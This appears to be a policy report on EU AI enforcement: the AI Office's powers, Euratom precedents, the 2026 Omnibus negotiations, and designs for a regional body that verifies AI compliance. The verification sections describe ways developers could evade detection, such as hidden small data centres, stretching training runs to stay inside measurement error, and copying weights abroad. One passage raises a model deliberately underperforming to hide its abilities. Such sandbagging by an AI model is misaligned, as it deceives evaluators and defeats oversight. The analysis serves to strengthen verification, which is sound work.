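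The AI Office also openly treats model providers differently depending on whether they have signed the code of practice. For those that have, it mainly checks whether they keep to the code. In its 2025 guidelines the Commission said that it might also count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Providers that do not sign have to show in some other way that they comply, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. In the summer of 2025 Meta refused to sign, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

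Two companies with equally risky models could therefore face different amounts of scrutiny. A signatory has already explained its methods, so the AI Office has less to find out, which is a fair reason for the difference. The difference becomes unfair if the AI Office accepts a signature in place of evidence, so that a signatory with poor tests gets fewer questions than a careful company that did not sign the code. The first months are mildly reassuring, because the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic closely about the July incidents although both have signed.

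A central enforcer may also vary its approach over time. The Commission's delays over Apple and Meta during the tariff dispute, described earlier, did not result from differences between countries. National authorities face political pressure as well, but the same pressure is unlikely to affect all of them at once.

Partial centralisation can even add another authority that interprets the rules. The AI Office applies the Act's transparency duties to a model developer's own chatbot, while national authorities apply the same duties to a competitor's chatbot built on that model. These authorities may disagree about how clearly a chatbot must tell people that it is a machine. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council urge the Commission and national authorities to prevent inconsistent interpretation and enforcement between the Act and other laws. However, they created no body to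 settle disagreements between the AI Office and a national authority over a duty they both enforce.

### The case for some variation

Some differences in enforcement between countries exist because the tools being checked perform differently in each country. An exam-grading tool may work well in German and badly in Maltese because its developer had less Maltese text to train it on. An authority in Malta would then have good reason to test it more thoroughly. If every authority ran the same number of tests, enforcement would look uniform, but Maltese pupils would get less protection.

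National enforcement also allows experiments. Nobody yet knows whether a workplace regulator or a telecoms regulator is better at finding a biased recruitment tool. Comparing Ireland and Germany may provide an answer after the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. National authorities have to report to the Commission every year, so the evidence could be easy to collect if they all record the same things, such as how many tools they tested, what they found and how long each case took. If each authority chooses its own categories, the EU will have the disadvantages of varied enforcement but learn little from it.

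Differences in enforcement between countries mainly burden smaller providers. A large developer can employ lawyers in every country, but a Spanish start-up with ten employees may decide not to sell its tool in Germany if it cannot predict what the authority there will require. Firms may also seek out the most lenient examiner. A provider that needs an outside assessment can choose a testing organisation in another member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the Union, so a careless assessor in one country could lower the standard everywhere.

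The best argument for keeping several authorities is that one can act when another does not. Norway applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, and its small data protection authority was dissatisfied with how the lead authority, Ireland's, was handling Meta's personalised advertising. In July 2023 the Norwegian authority used an emergency power to ban the practice in Norway for three months. It then asked the European Data Protection Board to extend the ban, and in October the Board instructed the Irish authority, which had not imposed a ban by itself, to impose one for the whole European Economic Area.

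Norway could do this because it had the power to act alone for a short time, and a board could then extend its measure to the other countries. Articles 79 to 81 of the AI Act set up a similar arrangement for the systems that national authorities supervise. The Act gives those authorities no such emergency power over general-purpose models or systems in the AI Office's charge, so if the Office declines to act, the model or system stays on sale in every member state.

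## Why do governments resist central enforcement, and what do they win?

Governments resist central enforcement most strongly where it would bring EU officials close to their armed forces, police and courts. They have often won exceptions for these areas, but they have rarely kept EU enforcers out altogether. France won an exception for its nuclear weapons in 1957, and several governments won narrower ones for policing and justice while negotiating the AI Omnibus in 2026.

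### Why six states accepted inspectors in 1957

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg negotiated Euratom alongside the Common Market, which later became the EU's internal market. The Euratom talks were long and difficult because national interests differed so much, according to *The failure of Euratom*, an account by the Luxembourg research centre CVCE.

Common inspection was partly a response to French worries about Germany. The war had ended only twelve years earlier, and France wanted strict control over any German nuclear industry. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but did not want to be the only country inspected. Giving inspectors the same powers in all six countries suited both governments.

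The six also needed energy. The Suez crisis of 1956 had shown how easily a conflict could interrupt Europe's oil supply, and governments hoped that nuclear power would replace some of the oil. But the United States, the main supplier of enriched uranium, wanted assurances that buyers would not use it for weapons. One European inspectorate could give those assurances for all six countries, and the United States accepted this in an agreement with Euratom in 1958.

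It also helped that Western Europe had almost no commercial nuclear industry to inspect in 1957. Few companies therefore had secrets or profits to defend against inspectors. By contrast, the AI industry was already rich when legislators wrote the AI Act.

### What France protected

The French army wanted nuclear weapons and feared that Euratom would interfere. France therefore opposed giving the new organisation any powers over military uses, according to CVCE's *Euratom* (2012). French leaders told their partners that the National Assembly would never ratify a treaty that ended the weapons plans. The threat was credible because the Assembly had rejected a treaty for a common European army in 1954.

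The humiliation at Suez made France more determined to have a bomb. France would promise to give up military uses of nuclear energy only if the whole world disarmed, which nobody expected. In January 1957 the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, gave in because he wanted above all to save the Common Market. As CVCE recounts, he accepted that supervision would not cover national defence facilities. France tested its first nuclear weapon three years later.

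The resulting exemption is in the last paragraph of Article 84. In the unofficial 1996 text, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, the exemption covers material for defence needs while it is being specially processed for that purpose and, after processing, while it is in a military establishment under an operational plan.

The exemption is narrower than Adenauer's concession sounds, because it covers particular material, not a whole country or company. If a French firm makes power-station fuel in one hall and submarine fuel in the next, the uranium in the first hall stays under inspection. Inspectors can also track the submarine uranium until its special processing begins.

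Article 84 also bans discriminating between uses, which lets a government openly declare a military use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 later banned states without nuclear weapons from making them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance.

The Euratom Treaty does not make clear how inspectors should treat a plant that does both civilian and military work. Regulation 302/2005, which applied until 2025, settled this in favour of the governments. For plants and material that Britain or France might assign to defence, the Commission had to agree with the government concerned how far the inspection rules would apply.

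France can also veto stricter inspection, because Article 85 requires the Council to act unanimously when it adapts the safeguards procedures to new circumstances. The same rule protects the inspectors, since a government that wanted weaker procedures would need the consent of all the others.

### Later friction in France and Britain

The arguments continued after the bargain of 1957. During the 1960s France traded in nuclear material without going through Euratom's supply agency, which the treaty had put in charge of supply contracts. Article 76 required the Council to either confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years, and it had done neither. France argued that the rules had therefore lapsed. The Commission took France to the Court of Justice, which ruled in December 1971 that they remained in force.

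France has been more successful in presenting the state, rather than the company, as the party under inspection, a position Techniques de l'Ingénieur describes. Two treaty rules give this view some practical effect. French officials may escort the inspectors, and operators must tell the national authorities about the technical declarations and accounts they send to the Commission. The government therefore knows what operators report to the Commission, and can notice if an inspector's questions come close to military work.

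Even so, France has less control over Euratom's inspectors than over those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who need French accreditation. Euratom carries out far more inspections in the country than the agency does.

Britain stayed out of Euratom in 1957, partly because its nuclear authorities wanted to concentrate on their own power programme. When it joined in 1973, it had a nuclear weapons programme. The main dispute over military uses began with JASON, a small reactor in Greenwich that the Royal Navy had used for training. When Britain dismantled the reactor, the Commission used the treaty's health rules to demand data on the radioactive waste. The Commission argued that the treaty exempts defence only through specific articles, such as Article 84 on safeguards.

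The Court of Justice disagreed in April 2005, in a case in which France supported Britain. It held that the Euratom Treaty does not apply to military uses at all. The two governments won a wider exemption than Article 84 had given them.

Britain left Euratom because the government wanted to leave the jurisdiction of the Court of Justice, which hears Euratom cases. The decision had little to do with Euratom's inspectors, and the government promised to keep inspection standards as high as before. A government can therefore leave a common inspectorate it values because it objects to the court above it.

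### The objections of February 2026

The AI Omnibus started a similar argument. In February 2026 Cyprus, then chairing the Council, circulated a second compromise text and gave governments eight days to comment. The Council of the European Union's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), working document WK 3257/2026, contains the replies of 21 member states.

The draft gave the AI Office sole charge of systems whose developers had also made the underlying model, except in regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office would also supervise systems in very large platforms and search engines.

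Austria objected most strongly, opposing any rule that displaced the supervisors a country had chosen, above all for police, border and court systems. It argued that a supervisor gains detailed knowledge of the organisations it checks, so nobody with political authority should be able to use it to interfere with a court or a police investigation. In its view, the AI Office could not "by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". Austria also wanted national authorities to enforce the Act's prohibitions, because these protect fundamental rights.

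The Netherlands feared that the AI Office might inspect Dutch government premises without understanding the work done there. It also foresaw a gap in supervision, because national authorities could do nothing if the AI Office declined to pursue a case. The gap would widen as smaller organisations learned to build general-purpose models. The Netherlands proposed sharing competence over public benefits, policing, migration, justice and elections.

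Poland also argued that an investigation of public bodies' AI systems could give the Commission access to the sensitive records those bodies keep on millions of people. It saw technical and organisational advantages in central supervision, but it wanted national authorities involved whenever the AI Office examined a public body's system.

Other governments were defending existing regulators. Germany did not want the AI Office to replace financial supervisors for credit scoring and insurance. Germany also called it arbitrary to choose a supervisor based on who developed the model rather than how risky the system was. This is a good objection, because a credit-scoring tool poses the same risk to a bank's customer no matter who made the underlying model.

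Ireland warned against centralising enforcement further before there had been time to judge the Digital Services Act, which divides powers between the Commission and national authorities. It suggested that the AI Office should act on large platforms only if the authority in the company's home country had not. Many of these companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the proposal would have let Irish authorities act first. That interest does not make Ireland's argument wrong, since the Commission had issued its first fine under the Act, against X, only in December 2025.

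The draft obliged national authorities to help the AI Office, and Sweden feared that large requests would disrupt the authorities' own plans. The EU's general market surveillance regulation lets an authority refuse another authority's request if helping would seriously impair its own work, and Sweden wanted the same right for requests from the AI Office.

Spain did not object to giving the AI Office sole charge of these systems. But some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale, and the draft also put the Commission in charge of those assessments. Spain thought certifying systems and then policing them would undermine the Commission's independence. If the Commission approved a system that turned out to be dangerous, its own officials would have to investigate the approval.

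Few governments rejected central enforcement outright. Germany supported it for large platforms and for systems whose developers also make models with systemic risk, and thought this could reduce national authorities' workload. Denmark was positive about the draft as a whole. Sweden supported letting the AI Office supervise a deployer that belongs to the same undertaking as the developer. Slovakia welcomed the greater role the new draft gave national authorities. France reserved its position on all the articles about the AI Office's powers.

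### What the governments won

The table compares the main requests with the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Request | From | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Keep police, border and court systems national | Austria, Netherlands | Exceptions for systems that police and border authorities provide, and for the administration of justice |
| Keep prohibitions national | Austria | No change |
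| Keep credit scoring and insurance with financial supervisors | Germany | Exception for systems that financial institutions provide |
| Share competence in sensitive public areas | Netherlands | Sole competence remains, apart from the exceptions |
| Let national authorities raise concerns unasked | Slovakia | Right to request action, with an answer within four months |
| Involve national authorities when a public body is under examination | Poland | The national authority must assist the AI Office |
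| Let the home authority act first on platforms | Ireland | No change |
| Limit the AI Office to cross-border cases | Estonia | No change |
| Allow authorities to refuse to help | Sweden | Duty to help remains |
| Separate certification from policing | Spain | The Commission must delegate the assessments |
| Set out penalties in the law itself | Estonia, Netherlands | The Act now contains the rules on penalties |

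The table shows which kinds of demand made it into the final text, but a match does not prove that the request caused the change. The European Parliament also negotiated the text, and some governments had raised the same points earlier.

Governments did best at protecting their own institutions. Austria had warned that a police force might build a general-purpose model and then a system for its own use, which would put the force under the AI Office. The final exception covers almost exactly that case, despite the drafting problem described earlier. It does much less in cases where a company sells its own system to the police.

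The financial exception has a similar limit. If a bank builds both a model and a credit-scoring tool, its usual supervisor stays in charge. If a model developer sells such a tool to the bank, the AI Office supervises the developer and the financial supervisor checks how the bank uses the tool. Germany had asked for an exception covering the whole field and got roughly half of that.

Spain's success was more complete. The draft had allowed the Commission to delegate assessments to the independent testing bodies, and the final text requires it to. The separation is not total, because the AI Office is still formally responsible and the Commission can withdraw work from a body that does it badly. Spain also wanted to prevent the Commission from favouring particular testing bodies, but the final text has no rule on how to choose them. Spain did win a smaller request, and the AI Office must share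 what it learns from outside experts' monitoring with the relevant national authorities.

The Dutch gap is smaller but still there. A national authority can now demand a reasoned answer, but it cannot take over a case that the AI Office declines. The governments had themselves widened the gap. Agence Europe noted that the first compromise would have required the AI Office to open proceedings when it had a reasonable suspicion, while the second only allowed it to. Austria objected that market surveillance authorities have a duty to act when they find a breach. Under the final text, opening an investigation remains optional, but the AI Office must adopt a decision if it finds that a company has broken the rules.

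Sweden won very little. National authorities must give the AI Office "the necessary assistance", and the article contains no ground for refusal. Under a separate rule, an authority "may" carry out a whole investigation for the AI Office, so an overstretched authority could probably decline. It can also refuse to lend its experts, but it would have to help if a company blocked an inspection.

Portugal asked how the AI Office would share reports of serious incidents with the countries where the incidents happened. The final text guarantees a copy only to the provider's home authority. If a chatbot harms people in Lisbon and its provider's European office is in Dublin, the Irish authority is sure to receive the report, but the Portuguese authority has to rely on the general duty to cooperate.

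Austria, the strongest critic of the AI Office's new role, also wanted to give the office stronger powers. It complained that the draft left the AI Office more restricted than a national authority, for example by letting companies ignore a simple request for information. It asked for daily penalties against companies that ignored orders to correct a system, and the final text includes them. Austria objected to the choice of supervisor for sensitive systems but did not want weaker supervision.

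Voting rules explain much of the difference between 1957 and 2026. All six founding states had to ratify the Euratom Treaty, so France could insist on its exemption on its own. The AI Omnibus needed only a qualified majority in the Council, normally 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population, so Austria could not block it without allies. Several governments were worried about policing and justice, and their concerns led to exceptions, while Ireland's proposal on platforms conflicted directly with Germany's support for central supervision.

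Some governments also weakened their case for national enforcement, because it is hard to argue that national authorities should keep a task while asking for more time to appoint them. Germany had suggested giving member states more time to set up their supervisors, or a pause before the Commission took late ones to court, and Ireland wanted the idea considered. The deadline had passed six months earlier, and the final text did not extend it.

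### Defence and national security

The AI Act's exemption for defence predates the Omnibus. The Commission's original 2021 proposal exempted only AI systems for exclusively military purposes. Governments in the Council widened the exemption to defence and national security, which also covers intelligence services. Their argument was legal as well as political, because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

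Article 2(3) of the Act now excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army, an intelligence service or a private contractor. The Act also does not affect the member states' powers over national security.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells software for analysing satellite images to both an intelligence service and a farm insurer, the company must follow whatever rules the Act sets for that software, because it has a civilian market. The intelligence service's own use stays outside the Act. If an army lends a military surveillance tool to the police for use at football matches, the Act applies to that use.

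The defence exemption in Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty is easier to check than the AI Act's military exemption because it covers a physical material. Uranium that goes into a submarine leaves the civilian accounts, so inspectors can see how much has gone even if they cannot follow it. A company can sell one copy of an AI system to a hospital and another to an army, and nobody has to record the second copy for the AI Office.

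The AI exemption is also wider in one respect. Article 84 depends on special processing or storage in a military establishment, which an official could in principle confirm, whereas a national security purpose depends much more on what a government intends. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but that case concerned telephone and internet companies that had to keep customers' data. The AI Act expressly exempts private contractors too, so the ruling may help less against a government that stretches the exemption.

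The exemption is narrower for general-purpose models, because the part about exclusive purposes mentions AI systems and not models. A developer that sells its model to the public therefore cannot escape its duties by also supplying an army. But a model that a defence ministry builds for itself and never puts on the market would probably remain outside the Act. If the most dangerous models of the future belong to governments, the AI Office may have no power to inspect them, just as Euratom's inspectors cannot track uranium that goes into warheads.

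### Does centralising remove political pressure?

The usual answer to governments like Ireland's is that a European authority has less reason to favour a large local employer. Christoph adds that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation of data protection cases. Neither argument deals with pressure on the central authority itself.

The AI Office has some freedom in its daily work but no legal independence from the rest of the Commission, which is why *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "quasi-agency". The paper places it within DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. DG CONNECT also promotes Europe's AI industry, while other Commission officials negotiate trade with the United States.

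The EU treaties require the Commission to be independent and forbid its members to take instructions from any government. This protects the AI Office from direct pressure by governments such as Ireland's or the United States', but the Commission can still weigh a fine against its own trade policy. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially. Austria asked for the same duty to apply to the AI Office, but the final text adopted only the part of its request that concerned resources.

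The evidence of foreign pressure is fairly strong. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. After the Commission fined X that December, the United States barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the country. The US trade representative also threatened measures against European companies, naming the French model developer Mistral among them.

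The effect of this pressure is less clear. The Commission published the code in July 2025 with its safety and security chapter. After delays, it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. It also fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, after the trade commissioner had reportedly intervened. In these cases, pressure seems to have affected the timing more than the outcome. It may also have reduced the fines or prevented other cases from starting, but outsiders cannot see cases that the Commission never opened.

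Industry pressure has had a more visible result, though on the law rather than on a particular case. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years. Four months later the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, but it left the duties of model providers in place. The companies' request may not have been decisive, because the technical standards were late anyway.

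Leaving enforcement to national authorities would not remove foreign pressure either. A government that wanted to protect an American developer could threaten a small country's exports or investments more easily than those of the whole EU. Under the lead-authority rule in data protection law, it would often need to persuade only one authority. National authorities offer more protection where each can act alone, because the foreign government would then have to pressure many of them at once.

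Centralisation thus makes it harder for a home country to protect its own companies, but easier for a trade dispute to affect every case. The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it is willing to confront American developers, but ordering a popular American model off the European market would test that willingness much more.

### Would an independent agency help?

In its 2023 position on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, although its main role would have been to coordinate national authorities. The Commission instead set up the present office inside one of its own departments. Zenner and Koomen's campaign for a separate digital enforcement agency revives Parliament's idea but goes further, since their agency would take over enforcement.

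An agency's director could decide a case without asking the trade commissioner, and a fixed term would make it harder to remove a director who annoyed a foreign government. But governments usually have seats on an agency's management board, so an agency independent of the Commission could restore some of the national influence that centralisation was meant to reduce. The Parliament and the Council could also cut the agency's budget. The *Meroni* limits on agencies' discretion would make it harder to give the agency broad powers to decide which risks are acceptable.

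Euratom's inspectors are not independent of the Commission either, and nobody has campaigned much to separate them. They face less foreign pressure than the AI Office because they mostly inspect European companies. Their findings are also based on measurements that are hard to distort for political reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes part in more than half of their visits, so it might well notice if the Commission ignored a missing drum of plutonium. No outside body has a comparable right to check the AI Office's work.

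The AI Omnibus makes some political favours easier to detect. The AI Office must publish its decisions on AI systems, including any fines, and the same duty appears to cover a decision to close proceedings without finding a breach. It does not have to publish a decision not to open a case, but it must explain why it refuses a national authority's request. A government that suspects the Commission of sparing a company to secure a trade deal can therefore make it give its reasons in writing.

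## How could a regional body that verifies AI be organised?

A regional verification body would work between states and any global inspectorate, checking whether AI developers in its region comply with agreed limits or duties. The EU could model one on Euratom, extend the AI Act's division of enforcement between the Commission and national authorities, form joint teams of European and national staff, or have each country's inspectors check sites in other countries. The best choice depends partly on what the body has to check.

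### What there is to verify

Governments have not yet agreed on limits for such a body to enforce, so researchers start from rules that a treaty might contain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four questions:

- Did the developer use its chips in the way it declared?
- Does the resulting model have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test?
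- Did anything undeclared run on the chips that the inspectors know about?
- Are there large groups of chips that they do not know about?

A developer that wants to cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, but inspectors can enforce some rules without answering every question. To enforce a cap on the number of chips a company owns, for example, they only have to count the declared chips and look for hidden ones.

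Chips are the easiest to check, because they are physical objects and advanced ones have few uses besides AI. An inspector can visit a data centre and count them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes two less intrusive methods. One is a live video tour in which the auditor tells the staff where to point the camera. The other measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted computer. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but cannot make it seem closer.

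Hidden chips are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it needs an unusually large cooling plant. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, whose software found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips may have no traceable owner.

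The AI Act's systemic-risk threshold is 10²⁵ calculations. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in 29 days and 1,000 in under ten months. A developer willing to wait that long could therefore cross it at a site that satellites would probably miss.

To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of it and compare the results. To check that nothing else ran on the same chips, they could attach devices to the network cables or measure the chips' power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the network approach but does not cover the search for undeclared chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests slowing the connections between chips so that the chips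 can still run models for users but cannot train a large model together.

Automatic checks on what chips are doing have two weaknesses, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Users may disguise forbidden work as permitted work, and some forbidden research needs so few chips that the checks can be trusted only if they cover nearly every relevant cluster.

Inspectors may also have to check the security of model weights, including who can copy them and whether every copy is encrypted so that only approved chips can read it. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips, or devices on the network, might eventually confirm this without revealing the weights.

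The main risk in verifying evaluation results is that a developer tests one model and releases another. The developer and the verifier could run the tests on a small group of computers that both have secured, and release only a pass or a fail. This would protect the developer's secrets, but it would not show that the test measures the right danger.

Much of this technology is not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verification is feasible even at short notice if governments want it enough, but that most methods will probably need years of research first. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner. Developing a leading model has usually involved hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation, though that number could fall as AI does more of the work.

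### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Material accounting may reveal that a drum of uranium has been stolen, but it can't reveal that a model's weights have been copied, because the developer still has them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send abroad in about 27 minutes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that finds no direct nuclear parallel to the release of weights, and warns that such releases could undermine controls on hardware.

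Inspectors can still draw up a balance for computing time. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares what each hour was for, and inspectors compare the total with their own measurements of power use. A hidden run of 10²⁵ calculations would take about 7 million chip-hours. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 3%, or 2.2 million chip-hours, a run completed within one month would stand out at more than three standard deviations. A run spread over three months would be harder to detect, as is a slow theft of plutonium. If the error was the same systematic 3% each month, the run would amount to only about one standard deviation over the three months.

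AI also has no settled measure of danger like the 8 kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors use. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four AI proposals that set a limit on training, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a factor of a thousand. The right limit also falls over time, because better algorithms achieve the same abilities with less computing.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who run them, but that anyone who verifies an AI's capabilities must be as capable as the AI. That requirement is too strict for some tests, since an examiner can see that a model has broken into a practice network without having the skill to break in. The argument is much stronger for a model that might deliberately perform badly, because the examiner then has to recognise abilities that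 the model is hiding.

The last difference is that Euratom's inspectors can reach the material they are responsible for, while most leading AI developers are outside the Union. A European body could count the chips in European data centres, check how those sites protect copies of foreign models, and test models on sale in Europe. It would need help from the American government or a global inspectorate to verify a training run in Texas.

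Europe has more influence over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a European body could at least track where those machines go.

A regional body could still be useful, but these difficulties are a reason to start with chips and large sites, which inspectors already know how to count. The International Atomic Energy Agency also started small, when its first safeguards rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

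### Four possible designs

**A Euratom-type inspectorate** would employ its own inspectors. Data centres and developers would send it their declarations directly, and it would have the same rights of access as Euratom, including routine visits without suspicion of wrongdoing. One body would therefore hold all the information. The design would probably need a new treaty, however, because it is doubtful that ordinary EU legislation could give the President of the Court of Justice the role in ordering inspections that the Euratom Treaty does.

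The AI Act's split between the AI Office and national authorities suits the judging of products but is poorly suited to verification, because a data centre full of chips is neither a model nor a system. A company that only rents out chips is not the provider of the model its customer trains on them, so the Commission's powers over model providers do not cover it. Legislators would have to add a duty to declare chips and decide who checks compliance.

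**Joint teams** already supervise the largest banks in the euro area. After the financial crisis, governments doubted whether national supervisors had been strict enough with their own banks, and the European Central Bank took over their supervision in November 2014. It directly supervises just over 110 banking groups. A bank normally qualifies if it has more than €30 billion in assets, is especially important to its country's economy, or is one of the three largest banks in its country.

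A team of staff from the European Central Bank and the national supervisors oversees each of these banking groups. The team's leader works for the European Central Bank and generally comes from a different country than the supervised bank. The team examines the bank's risks and drafts decisions. These go to a board on which every participating national supervisor has a seat, and then to the European Central Bank's Governing Council, which normally has up to ten working days to object. National authorities supervise roughly 2,000 smaller banks under common standards, and the European Central Bank can take over the supervision of any of them if necessary.

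An AI body could copy this by leading mixed teams for the largest data centres and developers while national authorities checked the rest. The AI Act already takes a small step in this direction. Article 75a, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets the AI Office appoint investigative teams from national authorities if those authorities agree, whereas national banking supervisors have to take part.

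**Cross-inspection** comes from Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals with advanced nuclear programmes. In 1991 they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, which ABACC says keeps the results impartial.

In ISIS's *Afternoon Session*, Marco Marzo, a Brazilian official of the agency, explained how it worked in the mid-1990s. The two governments each proposed about 35 experts, and a small secretariat picked inspectors from this list for each visit instead of using permanent staff. It tried to pair a safeguards specialist with someone who knew how to run the kind of plant being inspected. The specialist concentrated on the books and measurements, while the plant expert was more likely to notice an undeclared change in the building. A four-member commission, with two members from each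 country, supervised the secretariat.

ABACC reports that by 2025 it had 98 inspectors, who carried out 119 inspections at 75 facilities. That is little more than one inspection per inspector, so most can keep their ordinary jobs. Unlike Euratom's arrangement, ABACC's also covers military nuclear activities. Marzo described the practical problems this caused at a Brazilian enrichment plant on a naval base, where inspectors were supposed to arrive unannounced.

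ABACC also differs from Euratom in having operators report to their own government's nuclear authority, which then reports to ABACC. This makes the design easier for governments to accept, but it gives each government a chance to see, delay or change the figures before ABACC receives them.

Reciprocity may be harder to reproduce in Europe. Argentina and Brazil each had plants that the other wanted to inspect. In the EU, a few of the 27 member states would host most of the large data centres, and a country with none would have little to gain or lose by sending inspectors.

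### Sharing the work with a global inspectorate

If governments also created a global AI inspectorate, the regional body would need a way to work with it. Euratom has had such an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency for half a century. Euratom's 1973 *Agreement between the Kingdom of Belgium, the Kingdom of Denmark* makes it responsible for collecting operators' reports, keeping central accounts and sending the agency monthly figures. The agency then verifies Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements.

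The agreement also limits how much routine inspection the agency may do. The earlier fuel factory receives 50,000 kilograms of uranium a year, which at 4% enrichment counts as 80 effective kilograms. The agreement allows such a plant 100 days of one inspector's time plus 0.4 days for each effective kilogram, so the agency could spend at most 132 inspector-days a year on routine visits. It must take account of Euratom's own work when deciding how many of those days to use.

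In the early years, the agency's inspectors often watched Euratom's inspectors work or joined them in mixed teams. This wasted a lot of time. Thorstensen and Chitumbo report in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the agency spent 450 inspector-days a year at one German fuel plant. In 1990 the two organisations probably took more than 600 samples between them when about half as many would have been enough.

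In April 1992 the organisations agreed on a "New Partnership Approach", based mainly on the principle of "one job, one person". If one inspector could count the fuel assemblies, a second did not have to watch. The organisations also agreed to share laboratories and instruments and to plan their visits together. At the German plant, the agency's effort fell from 450 inspector-days to 65. Its total effort in the countries covered fell from about 3,000 to 1,200, although the closure of two large plants explains part of that drop. Thorstensen and Chitumbo worked for the agency, so they were judging their own reform, but the saving is so large that it is almost certainly real.

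The IAEA still draws its own conclusions. In June 1992, its director general, Hans Blix, told its board that members would accept a genuine partnership with Euratom but not the delegation of safeguards to it. The agency has to give assurances to countries all over the world, many of which would not believe a group of European states that had inspected itself. Its board must also decide whether the agency can verify that nobody has diverted material, and it could not do so honestly if Euratom's findings were its only evidence.

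Two organisations can share work and still reach separate conclusions if each can check the evidence. For example, a Euratom inspector could install a sealed camera for both organisations. The seal showed whether anyone had tampered with the camera, another device recorded where the camera had been, and both organisations reviewed the pictures in Luxembourg.

A global AI inspectorate could similarly let European staff install a power meter, provided the inspectorate could choose some sites at random and read the sealed data itself. Under the 1973 agreement, if Euratom considers a plant's design information especially sensitive, the agency can examine it on Euratom's premises instead of receiving a copy. The same rule could apply to model weights, so that there would be one fewer place to steal them from.

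Cooperation depends on trust as well as rules. ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency have a similar agreement, which requires them to reach independent conclusions and avoid unnecessary duplication. Marzo found these two aims hard to reconcile in practice. He complained that five or six inspectors sometimes turned up at a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of material, and that each organisation brought its own measuring equipment. He blamed the agency's reluctance to coordinate on its difficult experience with Euratom.

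### A hypothetical case: the data centre in Portugal

In an invented case, EU law requires companies to declare every training run above 10²⁵ calculations before it starts. A cloud company in Portugal rents 10,000 H100 chips to an American developer, which declares that it uses them only to answer users' questions. An employee reports that the developer has been training a new model on them for two weeks. Electricity records show that the load barely falls at night, which looks more like training than answering questions. There could be an innocent explanation, such as the chips processing a large batch of documents around the clock.

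At the speed assumed earlier, the run will pass the threshold in another 15 days. Soon afterwards, the developer could copy the finished weights to another country. The table shows what would happen if the cloud company refused to let inspectors in.

| Design | Who is told | Who enters | Which judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom-type inspectorate | The regional inspectors | Regional inspectors, perhaps with Portuguese escorts | The President of the Court of Justice, within three days |
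| The AI Act's split | The Portuguese authority, which can alert the AI Office | Nobody, under the present rules for models | None beforehand; the Court of Justice can review a fine |
| Joint team | The team's European leader and its Portuguese members | The mixed team | A Portuguese judge, if national law requires one; the Court of Justice on legality |
| Cross-inspection | The secretariat and the Portuguese authority | Two inspectors from other member states | A Portuguese court; no regional judge |

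A Euratom-type inspectorate would probably get in first. It could call the visit a routine check, so it would not have to reveal the tip or prove a suspicion. Even with two days to prepare its application, three for the President's decision and one to arrange for the Portuguese police, inspectors could be inside within a week. Stopping the training run would be harder. If an appeal normally suspended sanctions, as it does for Euratom, the developer could finish training while the appeal was pending.

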